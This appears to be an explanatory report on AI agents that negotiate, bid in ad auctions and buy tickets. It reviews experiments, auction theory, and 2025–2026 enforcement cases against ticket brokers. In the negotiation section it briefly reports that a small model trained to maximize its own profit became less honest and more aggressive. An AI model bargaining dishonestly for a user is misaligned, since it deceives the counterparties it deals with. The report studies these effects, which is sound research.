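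The paper calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". A person may be good at this but not at haggling, or the reverse, so delegation could help people who used to do badly in negotiations and put others at a new disadvantage.

Project Deal seems to contradict this. Some participants asked their agents to bargain hard, but this had no significant effect on whether their items sold (p = 0.43) or on what they paid as buyers (p = 0.78). Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference was about $1 and not significant. Anthropic acknowledges the tension between the two studies.

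One possible explanation is that Claude interviewed everyone in Project Deal and Anthropic built the instructions from the answers, whereas participants in *Agentic Interactions* wrote their own instructions. If so, a good interview could reduce the disadvantage of being bad at instructing an agent. The tone of the instructions may also matter less than their content. An agent told its user's real minimum price and which terms they care about has more useful information than one told only to be tough.

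### When delegation helped people who didn't use it

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found an effect in the opposite direction in an experiment with 243 people in groups of three. Each player had colored chips and a private value for each color. On every turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software chose one of them at random to make the trade. A game lasted nine turns, and players earned a bonus for increasing the value of their chips.

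Each participant played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An advisor suggested a move that the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate moved for the player, who couldn't veto the move. Players decided on each turn whether to use the help, and the other players couldn't tell whether they had.

The researchers measured surplus as a share of the most that a group could have gained. In an earlier experiment without AI, groups averaged 0.537. Access to a delegate raised this by an estimated 0.084, while the advisor and the coach made little difference. People who never used the delegate for their own proposals also seemed to benefit. Their individual surplus averaged 0.218, which was 21.6 percent higher than the average of 0.179 in the games without AI. People who used the delegate averaged slightly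 less, at 0.201.

The proposed mechanism is that delegates make better offers, which the other players can accept. Suppose one player values a green chip at 80 cents and a red one at 20, and another player values them the other way around. Each gains $1.20 if they swap two chips for two, and $3.60 if they swap six for six. People tend to propose small, even swaps, which seem fair but leave much of the possible gain unused. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) similarly reports that people appear to follow unwritten fairness rules when they trade.

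In *Choose Your Agent*, proposals made with AI help moved about 12 to 13 chips on average, compared with about 10 for those people made alone. People often gave up this advantage when they used the advisor or the coach. Almost 30 percent of those who asked the advisor for a proposal changed it before submitting it, more often reducing it than increasing it. Only about 30 percent of those who used the coach changed their own offer after getting its comments. The delegate's proposals reached the other players unchanged.

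Accepted proposals that people made without help also created larger joint gains in the delegate games, averaging 3.11 compared with 2.68 in the advisor games and 2.75 in the coach games. This may be partly because each offer reveals something about what the proposer values. After seeing a delegate offer a lot of red for a little green, an unassisted player knows what to offer next.

The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests when it calls them "robust". The 21.6 percent gain has a p-value of 0.054, which rises to 0.16 after a correction for testing three kinds of help. The increase for whole groups was significant before the correction (p = 0.033) but not afterwards (p = 0.10). People also chose whether to use the delegate, so those who didn't may simply have been better bargainers. Some people counted as non-users may still have used it to answer other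 people's proposals, because the researchers counted only whether it had made proposals for them.

The advisor games had almost as many accepted AI-assisted trades as the delegate games (158 compared with 160), and these trades created nearly the same joint gain. Yet people who didn't use the advisor did slightly worse than players in the games without AI, although this difference wasn't significant. If good proposals alone were enough to help everyone, these people should have benefited too. Zhu, Thain and colleagues conclude that self-selection explains at least part of the benefit in the delegate games. They suggest requiring randomly chosen players to delegate, which would separate the two explanations.

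Nothing in the experiment suggests that delegates did well by exploiting unassisted players. But any benefit to others may be hard to get outside the laboratory, because only 19 percent of participants said they would choose the delegate for another game, while 44 percent preferred the advisor.

### Why the results differ

The first difference is whether skillful bargaining can increase the total gain. In the simulated retail sales, once a deal was certain, a better agent could only move money from one side to the other. In the chip game, players valued the colors differently, so a larger or better-chosen swap could benefit both. In Project Deal, agents could increase the total gain by finding a buyer for something its owner no longer wanted, but the haggling that followed was mostly about price.

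Negotiating over several issues creates more room for mutual gains, as delivery did for the sofa. In a job negotiation, a candidate who cares most about salary and an employer who cares most about the starting date can each give way on the other's priority. But agents don't always find such trades. In one of PieArena's job negotiations, pairs of business-school students achieved 87 percent of the largest possible total surplus. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96 percent, but two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved only 80 percent and two of Gemini 2.5 Flash only 75 percent.

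*Choose Your Agent* also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and agents with prompts written for the chip game did better than people. Better prompting and planning also helped in PieArena. When Zhu, Cui and colleagues added software that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round, Gemini rose to 86 percent and Claude to 90, but GPT-5 gained only one point. The software also helped weaker models catch up when different models negotiated against one another, so some of the disadvantage of a cheaper agent may be fairly easy to remove.

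It also matters whether everyone has a comparable agent. Anthropic gave some people a weaker agent without telling them. In *Choose Your Agent*, all three players could use the same delegate, and those without its help had chosen not to use it. That result is weak evidence about people who can't get an agent at all.

Equally matched agents can still waste surplus. In *Used Car Salesbots*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models bargain over groceries that the buyer always valued more than the seller did. With ordinary models, at least 97.5 percent of negotiations ended in a deal. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit, and it became a stronger but less honest bargainer. When they trained the buyer and the seller together, the bargaining became aggressive, favored the seller and reduced the total surplus. Every deal in this game produces the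 full surplus, so the total could fall only because more negotiations failed.

Better information didn't reliably help an agent in that study either. When a seller's agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew both sides' limits and the buyer's agent knew only its own, the buyer got 70 percent of the available surplus and the seller 29 percent. The other four models showed the same pattern less strongly, and it reversed when the buyer was better informed. Uninformed agents often opened with offers beyond the other side's limit, while informed agents made milder offers and conceded more. A user who gives an agent more information about the other side may therefore get a worse price.

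Warmer agents may be better at reaching deals. In a large competition between negotiation agents, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that warm agents got significantly better results than cold ones, largely because they reached more agreements. Reaching more agreements can benefit an agent's user without taking anything from the counterparty.

### Transfers and lost options

The table sorts the losses from negotiation by who, if anyone, gains from them.

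| What the agent does | Who loses | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a better price that the other side still accepts | The counterparty | The user, by the same amount |
| Holds out until the talks fail | The user and the counterparty | Nobody, unless one of them then deals with someone else |
| Misses a term that both sides would prefer | The user and the counterparty | Nobody |
| Pays more than the item is worth to its user | The user | The seller, who may gain more or less than the user loses |
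| Buys the only item before a rival can respond | The rival, who loses an option | The user, perhaps by less than the rival loses |

The price effects in Project Deal are transfers between buyer and seller. If an Opus agent buys something for $2.45 less than a Haiku agent would have paid, the seller receives $2.45 less. Clients also expect a human representative to bargain hard like this. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

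Haiku users apparently missed some deals, and so lost options. Someone else's gain need not equal that loss, as with the bicycle that went to whoever wrote first.

When money is limited, transfers can also reduce people's options. A participant who started with $100 and lost $14 through a weaker agent could afford about one fewer typical item. In the chip game, trades can reduce a third player's options because they change what the two traders have left to offer. If two players swap all their spare red and green chips, the third may have nobody left to trade with. The joint gain from a single trade doesn't include this loss, so the surplus of the whole group is a better measure.

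*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) studies markets such as freight, where many buyers and sellers first negotiate in pairs and a matching system then decides which deals go ahead. The system may discard an agreed deal if one party has a better one elsewhere. A trucking firm's agent could negotiate a high rate and still leave the firm without a load because the shipper preferred another carrier. The agent therefore has to get good terms for its user while offering the other side enough to prefer the deal to its alternatives.

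## Bidding agents in advertising auctions

When someone searches for a florist, the search engine holds an auction among advertisers before the results appear. Nobody could bid by hand in every auction, so many advertisers leave the bidding to software. A bidding agent only submits a number, whereas a bargaining agent exchanges messages with the other side. The auction's rules then determine who gets the ad slot and what the winner pays. A winner usually has to pay at least what the next bidder offered, which should protect rivals who value the slot more, but this protection can fail when agents do the bidding.

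### From a goal to a bid

*Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) describes how this *autobidding* works. The advertiser gives the agent a goal, such as getting as many orders as possible, and a limit. The limit can be a budget or a minimum return on spending, which shops often express as a maximum average cost per order.

Suppose a florist will pay $20 per order on average. For each search, the agent predicts how likely a click is to lead to an order. If the chance is 5 percent, a click is worth 0.05 × $20 = $1.00. The agent multiplies this value by a number that it adjusts over time, say 1.5, and bids $1.50.

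Most of the theory assumes a *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the next bid is $1.40, the florist pays $1.40 per click, or $28 per order. This is above $20, but the florist may win another search at $0.50 per click, or $10 per order. If both searches bring the same number of clicks, the average is $19 per order, which is within the agent's limit.

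An agent that is well under its limit raises its multiplier to win more auctions, and one that is over the limit lowers it. Under the second-price rule, no strategy beats using the same multiplier in every auction. With a multiplier of 1.5, an agent wins whenever a dollar of value costs less than $1.50, so everything it buys is cheaper per dollar of value than anything it passes up.

Because the limit applies to the average cost per order, an agent can spend more than the limit on some orders if others cost less. This also lets the agent outbid someone who values a slot far more.

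### Two slots and two agents

Suppose two web pages have one ad slot each, and a separate second-price auction decides who gets each slot.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser A | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Value to advertiser B | 0 | 1.00 |

Each agent maximizes the value it wins without paying more than that value in total. The best allocation gives slot 1 to A and slot 2 to B, for a total value of 2.00.

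Now suppose A's agent uses a multiplier of 200 and B's agent a multiplier of 1. A's agent bids 200 for slot 1 and 2.00 for slot 2, while B's agent bids 0 and 1.00. A wins both slots and B gets nothing. A pays nothing for slot 1, because B's agent bid 0 for it, and 1.00 for slot 2. The two slots are worth 1.01 to A, so its agent stays within its limit.

This is an *equilibrium*, meaning neither agent can do better by changing only its own bids. A already has both slots. To win slot 2, B's agent would have to pay 2.00 for something worth 1.00, and it has no cheap slot elsewhere to bring down the average.

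In another, better equilibrium, B's agent bids 3.00 for slot 2, A's agent bids its true values, and B wins slot 2 for 0.01. A's agent can't take the slot, because paying 3.00 would break its limit. But A's agent pays nothing for slot 1, so it can raise its multiplier without breaking that limit. Once the multiplier passes 100, A's bid for slot 2 is above 1.00 and B can no longer afford to win. The better equilibrium therefore lasts only if something keeps A's multiplier at 100 or below.

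When two buyers bid for the used bicycle, the price protected the one who valued it more. Here, A's agent takes slot 2 by paying 1.00, the slot's full value to B, even though it is worth only 0.01 to A. The agent only has to keep its total payment within a limit, and after slot 1 it can still spend 1.00. An agent that maximized value minus payment would never pay more for a slot than it was worth to A.

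A's own surplus also falls, from 1.00 to 0.01. A won't mind if it really wants as many orders as the limit allows, but it will if it chose that goal just because the form offered it. The seller collects 1.00 instead of 0.01.

### The price of anarchy

The *price of anarchy* is the highest total value any allocation could achieve, divided by the total value in the worst equilibrium. A ratio of 1 means no value is lost. In the two-slot example it is 2.00 / 1.01, or 1.98, and it approaches 2 as A's value for slot 2 shrinks towards zero.

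Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved in 2019 that the best possible total value is at most twice the total in the worst equilibrium. Mehta (2022) outlines the reasoning in *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting*. The right advertiser for a slot is the one who gets it in the allocation with the highest total value. In equilibrium, slots that go to the right advertiser produce their full value. Each of the others goes to someone who pays at least the right advertiser's bid, which is at least what the slot is worth to the right advertiser. Since no agent pays more than the value it wins, the equilibrium total is at least the sum of these payments, and so at least what the misallocated slots would be worth to their right advertisers. It is also at least the value of the correctly allocated slots. These two amounts add up to the best possible total, which is therefore at most twice the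 equilibrium total.

The theorem assumes that the agents know what each slot is worth, choose the best multiplier and have reached an equilibrium. Real agents may never reach one. Aggarwal and colleagues cite work showing that three bidders can cycle forever, but they also cite proofs that common learning methods still achieve at least half of the possible value on average.

The total, which economists call *liquid welfare*, also counts an advertiser's value only up to what the advertiser is able and willing to pay. It leaves out the people who see the ads. If showing an ad harms them, for example by making the page worse to use, Aggarwal and colleagues report that the price of anarchy has no upper limit unless the seller also sets suitable minimum prices.

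Real auctions may do much better than the worst case, because the example needs a slot that nobody else wants and a multiplier over 100. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions*, simulated 100 markets, each with 100 advertisers, a million searches and four slots per search. They compared three payment rules:

- In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids.
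- In a *generalized second-price auction*, long common for search ads, each winner pays the next bid down.
- In a *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction*, or VCG, each winner pays for the value that its presence takes from the others, according to their bids. With a single slot, this is the ordinary second-price rule.

When each agent used one multiplier throughout, compared with the generalized second-price rule, total value net of the costs to viewers was 2.59 percent lower under VCG and 4.60 percent higher under the first-price rule. In theory, first-price auctions are fully efficient when agents bid this way, so VCG lost roughly 7 percent of the possible value, far less than half. The average multiplier under VCG was 3.66. The data were entirely synthetic, so the 7 percent isn't an estimate of losses in an actual market.

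First-price auctions don't remove the problem completely. Agents in them can gain by using different multipliers for different kinds of search, and the worst case is then a factor of 2 again. In the simulations, this reduced the first-price auction's total value by only about 1 percent.

### Changing the auction

A seller can use chance to make it harder for an agent to buy a slot that its advertiser barely values. In Mehta's auction for two bidders, the higher bidder always wins if its bid is at least 1.7 times the lower one. Otherwise, the higher bidder wins 60 percent of the time and the lower bidder 40 percent. This reduces the price of anarchy from 2 to about 1.896.

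Winning outright in this auction costs about 1.12 times the other bid. In the two-slot example, A's agent would have to pay 1.12 for slot 2 but has only 1.01 to spend in total, so it couldn't shut B out. But Mehta also proved that the benefit disappears as more bidders compete for each slot. With many bidders, an auction can't guarantee much more than half if it treats all bidders alike and rewards ordinary profit-seeking bidders for bidding their true values.

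A *boost* works better if the seller knows what each slot is worth to each advertiser. The seller adds c times this value to the advertiser's bid before ranking the bids, which lowers the price of anarchy to at most (2 + c)/(1 + c). With c = 1, the bound is 1.5. In the example, B's bid of 1.00 for slot 2 would count as 2.00, while A's boost would be 0.01. A's agent would have to pay 1.99 for that slot, nearly twice what it can afford.

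If the seller's estimates are always between 80 and 100 percent of the true value, using them as minimum prices lowers the bound to 1.2, or to 1.11 if the seller also adds boosts. Minimum prices help in the example because A's agent would have to pay at least 0.80 for slot 1, leaving little for slot 2. However, Mehta points out that the seller may not have such estimates if a separate company runs the bidding agent.

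### The difficulty of finding a good equilibrium

A platform could also keep the same auction and try to steer the agents towards one of the better equilibria. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proved that this is hard in general. Any equilibrium achieves at least half the value of the best one. Finding one guaranteed to do even slightly better than half is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. It is equally hard to tell whether a market has any equilibrium that achieves noticeably more than half of the possible value.

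The proof builds large markets that contain many copies of an arrangement like the two-slot example. In each copy, the price of the first slot depends on whether other agents' multipliers satisfy a logical condition. If they do, the first slot is expensive and its winner has no money left to buy the second. Finding some equilibrium in these markets is easy, but finding a good one amounts to satisfying as many of these conditions as possible, which is a known hard problem.

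The problem becomes only partly easier when agents never reach an equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of learning agents, getting within a factor of 1.22 of the best outcome is still NP-hard. These are worst-case results, so a platform may well find improvements in its own market, but there is little reason to expect a steering method that works for every market.

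### Misreporting to one's own agent

So far the advertisers have told their agents the truth, but *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) found that they may do better by lying. In this study, each user tells an agent what an item is worth to them, and the agent tries to maximize value minus payment over a long series of auctions. It starts with random bids and gradually shifts towards those that would have earned more in the past.

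In a second-price auction between bidders who value an item at 1 and 0.5, textbook theory predicts that the first will win and pay 0.5. In the simulation, the first agent won almost every time but paid only 0.27 on average. It soon learned to bid above 0.5, and from then on every bid available to the other agent earned nothing. The other agent therefore had no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.1 and kept spreading its bids over the whole range.

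A third user who values the item at 0.4 can exploit this. If this user is honest, their agent always loses to the agent of the user who values it at 0.5. If they claim a value of 1, their agent nearly always wins and pays about 0.27, gaining them 0.13 each time. The rival user gets almost nothing despite valuing the item more, and the total value per auction drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

Kolumbus and Nisan found no such incentive to lie in a first-price auction for a single item. In a first-price auction for two ad slots, one producing half as many clicks as the other, users could gain by lying. When two users in the same situation were honest, the seller received 31 percent of the total value. When each chose the best lie in response to the other's, one exaggerated as much as possible, the other understated somewhat, and the seller received 11 percent.

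These results are for two users whose preferences do not change. Kolumbus and Nisan expect smaller effects with many advertisers, though they say it is far from clear that the seller's losses would be small. Earlier work found that agents come to bid truthfully in second-price auctions if they all first bid at random for long enough. Kolumbus and Nisan's companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), extends the analysis to other games and concludes that a system may lose its original properties when people use it through learning agents.

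Advertisers who give their agents a budget instead of a value can also gain by misreporting. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) gives an example with two advertisers and four searches. The first advertiser has a budget of 20 and values the searches at 2.1, 40, 30 and 20. The second has a budget of 49 and values them at 1, 20, 25 and 100.

| Budget the first advertiser reports | Searches it wins | Its value | Its payment | Second advertiser's value | Seller's revenue |
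|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (true) | 1 and 2 | 42.1 | 19.11 | 125 | 54.11 |
| 10 | 1, 2 and 3 | 72.1 | 10 | 100 | 30 |

The first row shows the worst equilibrium for the first advertiser when it reports its true budget. That report also allows an equilibrium in which it wins three searches, but reporting a budget of 10 makes this the only possible allocation. Total value rises slightly because the third search is worth more to the first advertiser than to the second, but the second advertiser loses that search and the seller's revenue falls by almost half.

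Alimohammadi and colleagues found that advertisers have less reason to misreport when they value the same searches highly, because every search then attracts strong competition. Advertisers can gain more by misreporting when each has a niche, as in this example.

### Agencies that bid for rivals

Many advertisers hand their bidding to a marketing agency, which may also represent their competitors. *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2019) gives an example with one ad slot and bids of 4, 3 and 1. If each bidder has a different agency, the winner pays 3. If the two highest bidders share an agency, it can withhold the bid of 3, and the winner pays 1. The client whose bid is withheld would have lost anyway, so the only change is that the winner keeps 2 that would have gone to the search engine.

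When a page has several slots, an agency can also affect what independent advertisers bid. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) analyzes this effect under the generalized second-price rule. The middle columns below come from an example in the paper. The last column shows the result if one agency represents the first and fourth advertisers and lowers the fourth's bid as far as it can without losing the slot.

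| Advertiser | Value per click | Clicks | Competitive bid | Bid with a shared agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 20 | Above 3.15 | Above 3.00 |
| Second | 4 | 10 | 3.15 | 3.00 |
| Third | 3 | 5 | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| Fourth | 2 | 2 | 1.60 | Just over 1.00 |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The third advertiser, which is independent, bids the amount at which it would be equally happy to keep its slot or to move up one and pay its own bid. Its current slot is now cheaper, so it gains less by moving up and lowers its bid. The second advertiser then lowers its bid for the same reason. The seller's revenue falls from 96 to 87, and the first, second and third advertisers each save 3. Two thirds of the seller's loss therefore goes to advertisers outside the agency.

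Decarolis and Rovigatti estimated the size of the effect from nearly 40 million keyword auctions on Google between 2014 and 2017. Seven agency networks handled most of the large advertisers' bidding. Mergers changed which advertisers shared a network, and the researchers used these changes to separate the effect of concentration from other influences on prices. In markets affected by a merger, the average increase in concentration reduced Google's revenue by 11.3 percent. Prices per click fell, but the number of keywords and searches did not.

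*Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues, 2023) uses a search engine's internal records for 71 popular keywords in 2010 and 2011. For each keyword, one agency represented exactly two of the advertisers. The paper detects coordinated bidding for 55 percent of the keywords and estimates that it reduced revenue by at most 5.3 to 10.4 percent. About three quarters of the loss came from independent advertisers lowering their bids, as the third and second advertisers did in the example.

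Agencies can also keep clients from competing with each other without changing how much they bid, for example by keeping each client off searches for the others' brand names or showing their ads in different areas. This is generally legal in the United States and the European Union if the agency decides on its own, but advertisers who agreed to it among themselves could break competition law. Because Google earned 75 to 80 percent of American search-ad revenue at the time, Decarolis and Rovigatti see the agencies as a partial check on its market power. Their 11.3 percent estimate is for the short run, since Google can respond by raising minimum prices or offering fewer slots.

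### Who runs the bidder

A platform could also respond by placing bids on the advertiser's behalf. The American Economic Association quotes Decarolis as warning that this could be "quite dangerous", because platforms could keep their monopoly power by supplying bidding tools that bypass the agencies.

Platforms often supply the bidding agent. The same company may then know the advertiser's limit, predict what each click is worth, write the auction rules and collect the payment. In the two-slot example, the platform would earn 100 times as much from the bad equilibrium as from the good one. An agent that spends up to the advertiser's limit may be doing what the advertiser asked, but the platform then collects the most the advertiser was willing to pay.

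Platforms have reasons to behave better than this suggests. When every agent spends up to its limit, the platform's revenue equals liquid welfare, a measure of total value, so the platform earns more by putting slots to better use. It also has the information about values that boosts require. If its agent serves advertisers badly, Kolumbus and Nisan would expect another company to offer a better one, although they question whether the agents that search engines supply do their best for the advertiser.

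Advertisers may find it hard to check an agent, because they would need to know whether a different multiplier could have bought more within the same limit. That depends on what rivals bid in every auction, and the platform holds those records.

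## Bots that buy tickets and book appointments

Concertgoers usually can't outbid each other for a seat the way advertisers can for an ad slot. Organizers often set one price, below what many fans would pay, and sell to whoever gets there first. Public offices also give appointments to whoever books first, often for free. This favors software, which is faster than people. Scalpers used software to buy tickets for resale long before personal AI agents existed, and their record shows how automated buyers can affect everyone else.

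### Why purchase limits fail

Ticket sellers usually sell tickets first come, first served and limit how many each person may buy. First come, first served is fair only if buyers are about equally fast. The limit works only if the seller can tell people apart, but a website tracks accounts, not people, and one business can control hundreds of accounts.

Speed and multiple accounts are most effective together. If each account is limited to four tickets, a fast buyer with one account gets four seats, and a business with 100 slow accounts gets whatever the fans have left. But if all 100 accounts are fast, the business can take 400 seats before most fans have chosen a row, without exceeding the limit on any account.

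A seller can make speed matter less by putting everyone who arrives before the sale into a random order, but a buyer with extra accounts still has an advantage. If 200 fans have one place each in the draw and a reseller has 800, the reseller can expect about 80 percent of the places at the front.

### One hundred tickets

Suppose an organizer has 100 concert tickets at $50 each. One hundred fans value a ticket at $150, and another hundred value it at $80. If they all enter a random draw, each group gets about 50 tickets. The tickets are then worth 50 × $150 + 50 × $80 = $11,500 to the people who hold them. They pay $5,000 in total, so their surplus is $6,500.

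Now suppose bots take all 100 tickets and the resellers ask $140 for each. Only the first group buys, so the tickets are worth $15,000 in total to the people who use them. The fans' surplus falls to 100 × $10 = $1,000, and the resellers make a gross profit of 100 × $90 = $9,000.

Total value rises by $3,500 because 50 seats go to people who value them more. The resellers collect all of that, plus $5,500 that the fans would otherwise have kept. Even the first group does worse, although all of them now get in. Each is now certain to gain $10, but in the draw each had an even chance of gaining $100, or $50 on average. Fans in the second group gained $15 on average in the draw and now get nothing.

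| How the tickets reach fans | Total value | Fans' surplus | Organizer's revenue | Resellers' gross gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, no resale | $11,500 | $6,500 | $5,000 | – |
| Bots buy everything and resell at $140 | $15,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $9,000 |
| Random draw, then fans resell to one another at $140 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | – |
| Organizer charges $140 | $15,000 | $1,000 | $14,000 | – |

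The third row shows that the extra value comes from resale and doesn't require bots. If only real fans could enter the draw, the 50 winners who value a ticket at $80 could sell to the 50 losers who value it at $150, and the fans would keep the whole gain. In practice, a resale market also attracts people who don't intend to go to the concert.

The organizer could eliminate resellers' profit by charging $140, but fans would then be no better off than they are with the bots. Many artists don't want to charge that much, and the fans who can pay the most aren't always the ones who most want to go.

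Resellers can also misjudge demand. If they fail to sell 24 of the 100 tickets, the other 76 are worth $11,400, slightly less than in the random draw, and 24 seats stay empty.

### The cost of the race

The resellers have $9,000 left after paying for the tickets, but they also have to pay for software, accounts and staff. Economists call this kind of spending *rent-seeking*, which means using resources to capture a gain without creating anything of value. If the resellers spend more than $3,500 racing one another, society would have been better off with the random draw.

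It doesn't take many competitors to reach that figure. In a standard model by the economist Gordon Tullock, each competitor's chance of winning a prize equals its share of everyone's spending. In total, n equal competitors for a $9,000 prize spend $9,000 × (n − 1)/n. Two resellers would spend $4,500, which reduces the net value from $15,000 to $10,500. Five would spend $7,200 and leave $7,800. Some of this money goes to programmers and other workers, but society loses whatever useful work they could have done instead.

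Leslie and Sorensen (2014), in *Resale and Rent-Seeking*, estimated both effects for a sample of major rock concerts, using records from the original sales and from resale sites. Resale moved tickets to people who valued them more, but the extra effort people put into buying early and the costs of reselling offset an estimated third to a half of that gain, depending on the version of the paper. On these estimates, resale was still worthwhile overall. The concerts took place in the 2000s, though, and automated buying may have changed the balance since then.

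### The BOTS Act and its cases

The US Congress unanimously passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act in 2016. It prohibits getting around the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or the order of a queue. It also prohibits reselling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part in getting around those measures or should have known about it. The law covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

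The first cases, which centered on automated buying, came in 2021, when the Department of Justice obtained three court orders with civil penalties, including one of $16 million. According to one of the department's complaints, the defendants had already promised not to use ticket-buying software to bypass security measures.

More recent cases have relied less on software. In August 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that between November 2022 and December 2023 the company made more than 107,265 purchases from Ticketmaster, the largest US ticket seller. It allegedly bought at least 379,776 tickets for nearly $57 million and resold some of them for about $64 million. The FTC also alleges that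 the company used 277 accounts to buy 1,530 tickets to one Bruce Springsteen show that had a four-ticket limit.

Key Investment Group denies using bots. A spokesperson quoted by PYMNTS accused the FTC of turning a law aimed at malicious software "into a weapon against legitimate businesses and consumers". The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the BOTS Act doesn't apply to people who don't use bots and that Ticketmaster had condoned its purchases.

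In April 2026, Chief Judge George Russell refused to dismiss the FTC's complaint. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) holds that the law applies to "any person" who gets around the protections, and notes that the word "bots" doesn't appear in the law's text. Whether Ticketmaster condoned the purchases is a question of fact for a later stage. The judge had to assume that the complaint's facts were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the FTC's allegations are true.

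The FTC sued Elite Events, a ticket broker in Georgia, and settled the case immediately. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed on July 27, alleges that Elite exceeded the purchase limit at 2,431 events, bought 86,869 tickets for those events, and made more than $3.5 million in profit on them. The FTC describes hundreds of hired people who did much of the buying, many of them in Egypt or the Philippines. Job advertisements offered them $400 to $600 for a good week of 80 to 120 tickets, or about $5 a ticket.

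Under the proposed settlement, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), Elite and its two owners neither admit nor deny the allegations. The penalty is $10.758 million, but they have to pay only $300,000 unless they misrepresented their finances. The FTC attributes the reduction to their inability to pay in full. The payment is less than a tenth of the alleged profit, so the penalty alone may not deter other brokers. But the order also permanently bars the owners from using automated software to buy tickets.

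A larger case followed on October 15, 2026, when the government sued REPS & Company, a broker in San Diego. *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026) reports that the government alleges REPS has bought 18.5 million tickets since 2022 for more than $1.3 billion and made at least $120.8 million on high-demand shows. The alleged methods again include overseas workers and thousands of accounts. *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes* (Alston, 2026) reports that the government also alleges the use of bots.

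The complaints contain enough figures to estimate what brokers gained per ticket. All the amounts below are allegations, and those for Key Investment Group are resale revenue minus the purchase price, before other expenses.

| Broker and events | Tickets | Alleged gain | Gain per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Investment Group, 3,261 concerts and other performances | 321,286 | $5.66 million | $18 |
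| Key Investment Group, 38 Taylor Swift concerts | 2,280 | $1.22 million | $534 |
| Key Investment Group, one Bruce Springsteen show | 1,530 | $20,901 | $14 |
| Elite Events, events where it exceeded the limit | 86,869 | Over $3.5 million | $40 |
| REPS & Company, one Beyoncé concert | 7,624 | $833,323 | $109 |

The Taylor Swift tickets resemble those in the worked example, because fans were willing to pay far more than the original price. For most other events, the margin was small. A broker that uses 277 accounts to make $14 a ticket may spend much of that $14 on getting the ticket, and fans still lose their chance to buy at the original price.

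Ticket sellers don't always have a strong reason to stop bulk buying. The Key Investment Group complaint reproduces a 2018 Ticketmaster presentation about brokers with fictitious accounts. Ticketmaster had already traced more than 3,100 accounts to Key Investment Group, but it warned in the presentation that an across-the-board eight-ticket limit would have a "serious negative economic impact".

In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, for allegedly ignoring brokers who exceeded ticket limits. Claims Journal reports the allegation that Ticketmaster can collect fees three times on one ticket, at the first sale and then from both the buyer and the seller when it is resold. Live Nation responded in October 2026 that regulators were misusing the BOTS Act against the kind of platform the law was meant to protect (Houghton, 2026, *Live Music Industry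 News*).

### Canceled and disrupted sales in autumn 2026

Bots can also stop a sale. The country singer Garth Brooks added a November 7 matinee to two planned evening shows in Kansas City because many fans had missed out. More than 90,000 users joined the online queue when tickets went on sale on October 23. Brooks's team said most of them were bots, according to Hypebot's *The Bots Are Winning. Now Concerts Are Getting Canceled* (2026). The bots reportedly held seats across the floor and lower level, so fans couldn't buy them. The ticket seller, AXS, and the venue stopped the sale, and Brooks canceled the matinee.

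102.5 KNIX's *Garth Brooks Explains Why His Show Was Canceled* (2026) quotes Brooks's apology, in which he promised to "personally look into what can be done". Fans who had managed to buy tickets got refunds but missed the concert, and anyone who had hoped to resell a seat could no longer do so. Unlike the resale in the worked example, the cancellation left no one with a better seat.

Five days after that sale, the British singer Sam Fender postponed a presale for two stadium shows in Newcastle until the next morning. His team blamed a sophisticated bot attack. The ticket seller, Gigantic, confirmed that unusually high volumes of suspicious activity had caused technical errors.

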